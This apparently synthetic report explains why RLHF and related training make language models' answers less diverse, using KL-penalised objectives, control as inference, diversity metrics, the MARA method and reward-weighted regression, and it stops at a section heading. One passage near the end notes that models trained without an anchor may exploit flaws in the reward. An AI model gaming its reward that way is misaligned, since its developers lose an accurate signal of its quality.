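# Reward-weighted regression, control as inference and the loss of diversity in aligned language models

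## What preference training does to a language model, and how diversity is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as programs that predict text. Their developers then train them further, in large part on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This makes them far more useful, but often more uniform too. If an assistant is asked the same open question fifty times, many of its answers will make the same point in slightly different words, while the original predictor's answers would have varied more. Researchers have also reported that, after such training, models' confidence matches their accuracy less well and they express a narrower range of opinions.

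Two ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, bear on why aligned language models lose diversity. Control as inference treats choosing a good action as a probability problem, which gives a formula for the distribution of answers that training aims at. Reward-weighted regression moves a model towards such a distribution by sampling answers and imitating each one in proportion to its reward. Both ideas are older than chat assistants, and both lead to predictions definite enough to check. Checking them requires some probability, an account of how the training works, and a way to measure diversity, which is the hardest of the three to get right.

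### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy, and standard preference training treats its entire response as a single action, which earns one reward and ends the episode (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

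Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and a model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

Users and developers can flatten or sharpen such a distribution without any training, by changing the temperature T. The operation raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01; at T = 2 they become 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. As T approaches zero, only A remains. Temperature never changes the ranking, however, so no setting makes C more likely than A. (Real systems divide the token scores by T at every step, which for long responses is only roughly the same as reshaping the distribution over whole responses.)

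### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

With natural logarithms, the four-response example has an entropy of 1.14. Four equally likely responses would give an entropy of log 4, or 1.39, and a model that always gave the same response would have an entropy of zero. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. Here it is 3.13, so the model is as unpredictable as one choosing evenly among 3.13 responses.

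The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance, because the order of p and q matters. For a fair coin, p = (0.5, 0.5), and a biased one, q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.51 while KL(q‖p) is 0.37. With a stronger bias, q = (0.99, 0.01), the values are 1.61 and 0.64. As the probability of the rarer side approaches zero, the first value grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The first value grows because it is an average over p, which still gives probability 0.5 to the side that q almost rules out.

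A policy π can be fitted to a target distribution p by minimising either the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), or the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖p). If π can match p exactly, both have the same solution.

### The training pipeline

After pre-training a language model on a large body of text, developers train it further in several stages, together called post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired contractors. Maximising the likelihood of samples is a forward-KL fit to the distribution they came from, so the breadth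 of that distribution matters. Today the samples often come from another model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes one version of the open model Olmo 3 whose fine-tuning data consist of some 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models.

Next come comparisons. Contractors at OpenAI ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the winners. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

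P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp r(y₁) / [exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded pairs. Let the rewards of A, B, C and D be 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Then the formula has people preferring B to D 71% of the time, B to A 55% of the time, and B to C exactly half the time. Adding a constant to all four rewards would change none of this. The percentages also show how much disagreement a single score can absorb: Ouyang and colleagues found that their own training labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

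The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the KL coefficient β sets its weight. In the example, a policy that always answered B would earn a reward of 1.0 against the reference model's average of 0.855, at a KL divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20. With β = 0.1 its total is 0.88, so collapsing onto B beats not training at all. With β = 0.2 its total is 0.76 and it does not. (Neither policy is the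 best available under the objective.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains diversity by preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. How far it maintains diversity depends on β and on the rewards. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and the sampling loop, and fits the policy to the comparisons with a simple classification loss that has the same optimum as the RLHF objective. In this report, preference training includes both RLHF and DPO, and an aligned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference training or both.

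Many pipelines now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, and typically returns 1 or 0. *Tulu 3* used it as a small final stage, on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek then made it central to training R1, a reasoning model. Developers do not always keep the KL penalty, and Olmo 3's ran this stage without it. The order of stages also varies more now. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then distil them into a single student model. Leading companies do not publish their full recipes, so claims about what each stage does rest mostly on open models.

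### Measuring diversity

Researchers compare a model's diversity before and after these stages by sampling several responses to the same prompt and computing a score from them. The oldest scores count word sequences. One of these, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in the sample divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that corrects for length.

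These scores measure only wording. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express two different ideas, but only four of their six two-word sequences are distinct, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" express the same idea but score a perfect 1.0, because they share no two-word sequences. Karouzos and colleagues observed a similar mismatch in language models, where n-gram variety rose in the same models whose diversity of meaning fell.

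Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, such that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, but a given value is hard to interpret. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. However, two responses to the same prompt can score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured such pairs among model responses from the original study. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded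 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original results exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Neither team has a matched set of human answers, so these data can't show whether people's answers would be more diverse.

An average over pairs has a second weakness, which is that it saturates. Going from ten equally common, wholly unrelated answers to twenty moves the chance that two random draws differ from 0.90 to only 0.95. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles in such a case. The recipe is to put the similarities between all n responses into an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n, find the eigenvalues λᵢ, which then sum to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

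Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 when all n responses are identical and n when they are entirely dissimilar, so it can be read as the effective number of different responses. For two responses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.7, about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, the score is 1.53, so two different ideas count as about one and a half. The score is therefore only as good as the similarity measure it uses, and when it uses the same embeddings as the average distance, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. It also ignores quality, so random gibberish scores high.

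Collision probability asks how often two independent responses to the same prompt coincide:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

In the example, the collision probability is 0.365, and its inverse, 2.74, is another effective number of choices. It is lower than the entropy-based 3.13 because squaring gives rare responses less weight. If training deleted D and rescaled the rest, the plain count of possible responses would fall from 4 to 3, the entropy-based number from 3.13 to 2.70, and the collision-based number only from 2.74 to 2.49. How much the loss of a minority answer counts therefore depends on the measure. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores that vary in this way, with low-order scores more sensitive to rare items and high-order scores more sensitive to duplicates.

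Long responses are almost never identical, so for free text researchers replace exact matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1, which brings back the problems of embeddings. Collision probability does, however, allow a simple comparison with a target. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should resemble, so a ratio of 2 means half as many effective choices and a ratio below 1 means too much variety. They also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of KL(p‖π), where p is the target, so a close enough forward-KL fit keeps the model's diversity, by this measure, close to the target's.

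Where a program can check answers, there is a more practical measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, at least k of them, counting the c correct ones, and computing the share of k-sized subsets that contain a success:

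pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) here is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Plugging an observed success rate into the simpler formula would give a biased estimate.

Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first model's pass@10 is 0.999 and the second model's is still 0.5. Varied samples can therefore raise pass@k at larger k, and Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models rose from 0.2 at k = 1 to 0.8 at k = 100. However, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, so a model that uses one method of proof and a model that uses ten can have identical scores.

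### Within one model and between models

All of these measures can be applied to one model's answers or to answers pooled from many models. Diversity within models and diversity between them can vary independently. For example, if fifteen models each repeat a different answer, there is no diversity within any model but plenty between them. Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within a model from homogeneity between models, and report average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the responses of different models. Schaeffer and colleagues also measure the diversity of all the responses pooled together. When they told fifteen models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, an effective-number score related to the Vendi score rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within models and from 43.7 to 120.2 in the pool, but only from 6.5 to 8.1 between the models' average responses.

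Someone who draws repeated samples to solve a problem depends on diversity within a single model, while concerns about the wider culture are about diversity across the combined output of many models. Theories of how training moves a single policy away from its reference model apply directly to diversity within a model. They apply to diversity across models only through what different developers have in common, such as similar data or similar reward models.

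### Four responses

The example now has everything it needs. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the response to A.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Preferred to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.8 | – |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The reference model produces A most often, although A is slightly worse than B and C. B and C are equally good, but the model produces B twice as often as C, perhaps because B's phrasing is more common in the training text. D is both rare and poor. The question is whether training should keep the two-to-one ratio between B and C, make them equally likely, or eliminate one of them, and whether it should make A a little less likely or eliminate it.

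## Control as inference: the distribution that training aims at

For any rewards and any KL coefficient above zero, exactly one policy maximises the KL-penalised objective, and a short formula gives it. We can use this formula to work out what perfect training would do with A, B, C and D. The formula comes from control as inference, in which one supposes that the outcome was good and asks which actions probably led to it, instead of the usual question of which action will earn the most reward.

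### Inferring actions from success

Researchers developed control as inference under several names. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces it to Todorov's work on a duality between control and estimation (2008), Toussaint's on stochastic optimal control (2009), Ziebart's on maximum entropy reinforcement learning (2010) and Kappen's on KL-divergence control (2011). The derivations differ, but the framework and objective are the same.

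Levine considers an agent that passes through states s and takes actions a, earning a reward r(s, a) at each step. To each step Levine adds a binary "optimality variable" O, which equals 1 if the step was optimal, and defines its probability as

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp r(s, a)

Since a probability can't exceed one, rewards here must be zero or less. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward achieves this and changes nothing else. The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice, as Levine concedes, but it has a convenient consequence. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. If every step was optimal, Bayes' rule gives

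P(τ | O = 1 throughout) ∝ P(τ) · exp(Σ r)

So the posterior probability of a trajectory is its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward.

In the four-response example, each response is a one-step trajectory and the highest reward is 1.0. Suppose a judge approves a response with reward r with probability exp(r − 1). The judge always approves B and C, approves A 82% of the time and approves D 41% of the time. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep only those the judge approves, the shares of A, B, C and D are 0.47, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.02. These shares are the posterior, which so far differs little from the reference distribution.

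### Luck, and why text generation is free of it

Conditioning on success can favor a much worse action when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of −3 and a gamble that gives a reward of 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The gamble is far worse on average, with an expected reward of −9, but its probability of success (O = 1) is just over 0.10, compared with exp(−3), or about 0.05, for the safe choice. An agent that initially chose each option with equal probability and then conditioned on success would pick the gamble about two-thirds of the time.

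The error arises because the posterior, which conditions on a good outcome, changes the probabilities of chance events as well as those of the agent's actions. Good luck probably contributed to the good outcome, so the agent behaves as if it had some control over luck. Levine fixes this by holding the dynamics at their true probabilities and letting only the policy vary. The agent then averages over the possible next states using those probabilities, so it no longer overvalues gambles.

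Text generation doesn't need the repair. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so adding a given token always leads to the same next state. A reward model also gives the same text the same score each time. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, which training can change, so the posterior can't depend on lucky outcomes outside the model's control.

This holds only when the next state depends on the model's output alone. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a reader asked about models that query a search engine or talk to a person during training, which breaks this condition. The reply was that such a model has a separate distribution over actions for every state, that each distribution will probably collapse onto one best action, and that this is arguably desirable in reinforcement learning. Whether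 collapse is a fault therefore depends on whether people want a decision or a sample. For agents that use tools, the simple posterior also needs Levine's correction.

### The reference model as the prior

Levine's basic model starts from a uniform prior over actions, which loses no generality because the logarithm of any other prior can be added to the reward. For language models, the obvious prior is a model that already writes well. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one recurrent neural network on data, treated its next-token probabilities as a prior policy, and trained a second by reinforcement learning to improve on the first network's outputs. One of their aims was to preserve the diversity of the samples.

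With the reference model as prior and the rewards divided by β, the posterior becomes

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. (The prompt is the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out.) The same distribution is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, and the proof takes three lines. Start from the objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

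Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is Z times π\*(y), so

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximising J means minimising KL(π‖π\*), which is zero only when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the argument in this form and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by optimisation.

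Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while KL(π‖π\*) measures how far it still is from the target distribution. KL-penalised training is a reverse-KL fit to π\* for any value of β.

The target also has a simple meaning token by token:

π\*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · P(O = 1 | prefix, token) / P(O = 1 | prefix)

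Both probabilities of success are for responses in which the reference model writes the rest of the response after the given text. A token gains probability if responses succeed more often after it than they do on average after the prefix.

The table shows the target in the four-response example for several values of β. The last two columns give the effective number of responses, first from the entropy and then from the collision probability.

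| β | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.13 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.00001 | 2.56 | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.89 | 1.80 |

At β = 0.1 the target scores 0.93 on the objective, compared with 0.88 for always answering B and 0.855 for leaving the reference model unchanged. The best policy therefore makes A much rarer without eliminating it, and keeps both B and C. As β falls to 0.39, the collision-based number rises slightly, because moving probability away from the most common response makes the probabilities of the top responses more equal. Optimising a reward therefore does not necessarily reduce every measure of diversity, at least at first.

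### Collapse without the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this framework to language models. They first consider the case where β is zero, so the objective is just the average reward. Any probability on a response with less than the maximum reward lowers that average. If one response is best, the optimal policy always produces it. If several tie for best, an optimal policy puts all the probability on them, and every way of dividing it among them gives the same average reward.

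Korbak and colleagues argue that better exploration doesn't stop a policy from collapsing onto a single text, because a policy that has tried every possible text still maximises reward by producing only the highest-scoring one. A perfect reward model doesn't help either, because even if one text really were the best, developers wouldn't want a model that could write only that text. Even for tasks such as translation, where a single best output might seem enough, they argue that the full distribution is useful because it represents the model's uncertainty and because methods that combine many samples often beat the single most likely output. They also list experiments in which reward maximisation made generated text less fluent and less diverse, in areas including summarisation, dialogue and code.

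On their reading, the KL penalty not only slows this down but also turns the problem into Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and training approximates the posterior. One advantage of this view is that it lets developers distinguish specifying the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. It also makes reinforcement learning only one method among several. Filtering samples from the reference model, as the judge did above, approaches the same kind of target without any training.

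Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximisation without a KL term produces degenerate models, whereas some methods that minimise a divergence and aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work well, so they attribute the success to the divergence. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and that it gives developers little help in choosing β.

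That last gap matters for diversity because β sets the strength of the evidence. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, choosing β = 0.1 is like having ten independent judges and keeping only the responses that all ten approve. Response A passes one judge 82% of the time but passes all ten only 14% of the time. With β = 0.001 there are a thousand judges, and A effectively never passes them all. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same spectrum, from a modest update under a strong penalty to an update that treats the observation as certain. It adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a given KL distance. A run with a tiny β that stops early may still be far from its target.

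### Three predictions from one ratio

Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this equation, and three predictions follow from it.

Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability under the target distribution. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. The underlying preference can be slight. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the reward of B is 0.2 higher than that of A, the odds that a person prefers B are exp(0.2), or 1.22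 to 1, which is a 55% preference. The target multiplies the reference ratio of B to A by these odds raised to the power 1/β, which is a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.01.

Responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio. The reward term is zero, so β drops out, and B stays twice as likely as C in every row of the table. C does become more common in absolute terms, rising from 0.15 to 0.33, but only because A and D make room. Verifiable rewards produce this situation all the time, since every correct answer scores 1. A reference model that is right 1% of the time has a target at β = 0.1 that is right 99.6% of the time, and the correct answers divide that 99.6% in exactly the proportions they had before. (An entropy bonus, which some developers add to the objective, does alter the ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a bonus of weight η the target raises the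 reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). If η equals β, then B is only 1.41 times as likely as C.)

A rarer but better response overtakes a more common, worse one at a value of β that anyone can compute. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

B overtakes A when β falls below 0.2/log(0.50/0.30), or 0.39, and C overtakes A below 0.17. D never overtakes A because it is less likely under the reference model and has a lower reward. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible tokens, where one good region had a reward of 0.75 and another, much less likely under the reference model, had a reward of 1.0. According to the formula, the policy's preference should switch between the two regions at β = 0.132. In their simulation, the policy preferred the lower-reward region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at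 β = 0.10.

### How concentrated is the optimum?

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude from these ratios that, under common settings, the optimal policy itself lacks diversity. More computing power, more data or better optimisation would not help, because a perfect optimiser would only reach that concentrated distribution more precisely. This can happen in two ways. When rewards vary and β is small, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability. When rewards are equal, the response that the reference model favoured remains more likely, however small β becomes.

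Only the first route is a loss of diversity in the ordinary sense. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution "multimodal" if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that standard, a reference model that gives one correct proof 90% of the time and another 1% of the time was never diverse, and neither is the target, which keeps the two proofs in the same ratio. That is a fair objection to the target if the aim is to discover unusual solutions, but it does not explain why an aligned model would give less varied correct answers than its reference model.

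Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite result in an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which presents a method for training models that check reasoning steps. They prove that if the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The one-line proof is correct, because a positive number times an exponential is positive. From this they conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

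However, a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, response A has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a user would need to draw more than 400 million responses to expect to see it once. At β = 0.001, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the best actions as the coefficient approaches zero. Their theorem rules out total collapse but allows any amount of practical collapse, so the two results don't conflict.

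In this example, the target keeps C at one third even as β approaches zero, because the rewards of B and C are exactly equal. Reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score. If C scored 0.99, a difference no human judge could detect, then at β = 0.001 the ratio of C's probability to B's would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times smaller than in the reference model. For learned rewards, the target at very small β therefore puts nearly all its probability on a single text, which may rank first only because of an error in the reward model. The predicted loss of diversity is much smaller for verifiable rewards, which often give different correct answers the same score.

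### Two equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case on a real language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and trained it with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated this with several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03. In most runs the model learned to get nearly the full reward, but in all except one of the ordinary runs it ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which it had been more likely to give from the start.

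This is more collapse than the target distribution implies. Every text that ends in a valid 1 or 2 gets the same reward, so the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. If the model initially had an extreme preference for 1, the preserved ratio could look like a single answer, but that would not explain the runs that settled on 2. Since all the runs had the same target, something in training must have pushed them away from it.

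Part of the explanation is that a collapsed policy scores almost as well as the target. If the reference model is twice as likely to answer 1 as the alternative, then always answering 1 scores β log 1.5 below the optimum. At β = 0.001 that is 0.0004, where a correct answer is worth 1, so the pull back towards the original ratio is very weak. At β = 0, as in Olmo 3's training with verifiable rewards, the pull vanishes and every mixture of correct answers scores equally well.

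Meanwhile, gradient training pushes in the other direction. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. They show that the ratio of two outcomes i and j then changes according to

d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

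where the advantage a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability. If i and j are equally good, the more common one gains faster, with no sampling noise involved. Take a policy that starts with two correct answers at 0.30 and 0.15 and a wrong answer at 0.55. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the equation has carried the ratio of the two correct answers from two to one to more than ten to one.

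Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty merely opposes it. The advantage shared by equally good answers shrinks as the wrong ones disappear, so the ratio between their probabilities grows more and more slowly, not exponentially. Any penalty with β above zero also adds a restoring force that balances the reward exactly at π\*, so an exact gradient method would eventually return to the original ratio. A few hundred training steps with a β of 0.001 are too few for this. Sampling noise in finite batches also pushes the ratio randomly, which could account for the runs that ended on 2.

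### Changing the target

If the optimum is the problem, developers can change the objective so that it has a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues do so with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It takes a threshold τ for what counts as a good response, and among the good responses it picks as an anchor z the one with the highest probability under the reference model. Rewards below the threshold stay as they are. Every good response y receives the new reward

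r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the formula for π\* cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses get the same probability as the anchor. Good responses that were less likely under π_ref get a larger bonus.

In the four-response example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1.0 to 1.07. The target probabilities become 0.10 for A, 0.45 each for B and C, and almost nothing for D. If the threshold is 0.8, A also meets it and becomes the anchor. B's reward then falls to 0.85 and C's to 0.92, and the three responses share the probability equally. MARA thus removes differences in quality above the threshold, so a developer who uses it has to decide which differences are worth removing. It also treats every text as a separate response, so an idea that the model can phrase in a thousand ways would get a thousand shares of the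 probability.

On the "1 or 2" task, MARA behaved as its derivation predicts. Many runs learned to give both numbers at close to equal rates while still learning the format. The method worked with both the usual penalty and a forward-KL penalty, which has a different family of optimal policies.

Results on creative questions were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a learned reward model, using two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and two versions of MARA. They drew ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. "Distinct kinds" estimates how many really different answers were among the ten.

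| Method | Training reward | Test reward | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

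Both versions of MARA had higher test rewards and more varied wording than GRPO and RLOO. But embedding diversity fell under every method, and MARA recovered none of the loss. MARA with the usual penalty had the lowest value, although the differences between the trained models are within the margin of error. The count of distinct kinds has a standard error of about 0.25, so the rise from 3.88 to 4.14 could easily be chance, but the rise to 4.62 is more convincing. Ordinary training barely lowered this count, so MARA had little collapse to repair.

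The last test was in drug discovery, where a chemical language model writes molecules as strings and is rewarded for predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading algorithm for this task, and allowed each method 10,000 evaluations of the reward. On the first of two reward functions, the average number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. On the second, which accepts only molecules that chemists can make with one common type of reaction, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635. The number scoring above 0.85 rose by 11% on the first function and 12% on the second, though results varied widely between seeds.

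These figures count distinct molecules, which may still be structurally similar. Two broader measures, based on how much the molecules' substructures differ, showed no consistent improvement. On the first reward function, the number of clearly separate clusters above 0.80 fell from 67 to 59. The gains in yield also depend on the setting sigma, which multiplies the reward in REINVENT and so acts like 1/β. The results above use a sigma of 128. With a sigma of 256, MARA found fewer high-scoring molecules than plain REINVENT in three of the four comparisons.

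Other remedies change different parts of the formula. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current batch, which cancels the multiplier in their equation and leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the four-response example, these would be 0.28, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.03, so D would keep most of its original share. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, their method cut the distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. *SAGE*, presented at ICML 2026, keeps the reward unchanged and reshapes the reference distribution, using signals such as the model's uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. It retains some kind of anchor because models without one may exploit flaws in the reward.

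## Reward-weighted regression: learning by weighted imitation

Computing π\* from its formula is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible response. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) avoids that sum by using only samples from the current policy and a positive reward for each one.

### From payoffs to robot arms

RWR grew out of the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton proposed in 1989 for problems with an immediate payoff. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) found conditions under which this procedure always increases the average payoff, even when one update changes the parameters a lot. They proved this by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

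Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, adapted the idea to robots. They wanted an arm to follow a path with its hand without an accurate physical model of the arm. Their policy was a normal distribution centred on a linear function of the robot's state, so they could refit it by linear regression, with more weight on better-rewarded actions, which gave the method its name. After about two hours of robot time, a simulated three-joint arm had learned to give almost the same commands as the known optimal solution. A seven-joint arm tracked paths nearly as well after six hours, although its commands were further from the optimum. Kober and Peters (2010), in *Policy search for motor primitives in robotics*, later gave a version for whole episodes. They point out that EM methods have no learning rate to tune, a practical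 advantage over gradient methods.

For a language model, where one response is one action, the algorithm is as follows:

1. Sample responses y₁, …, y_N from the current policy π_n.
2. Give each response a reward R(yᵢ) greater than zero.
3. Divide each reward by the total to get weights wᵢ that sum to one.
4. Choose the new policy π_{n+1} that maximises Σ wᵢ log π(yᵢ).
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

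In the four-response example, 1,000 samples from the reference model contain about 500 As, 300 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 Ds. Multiplying by the rewards 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 gives total weights of 400, 300, 150 and 5. The refitted policy therefore produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.35, 0.18 and 0.01.

### Why weighted imitation raises the reward

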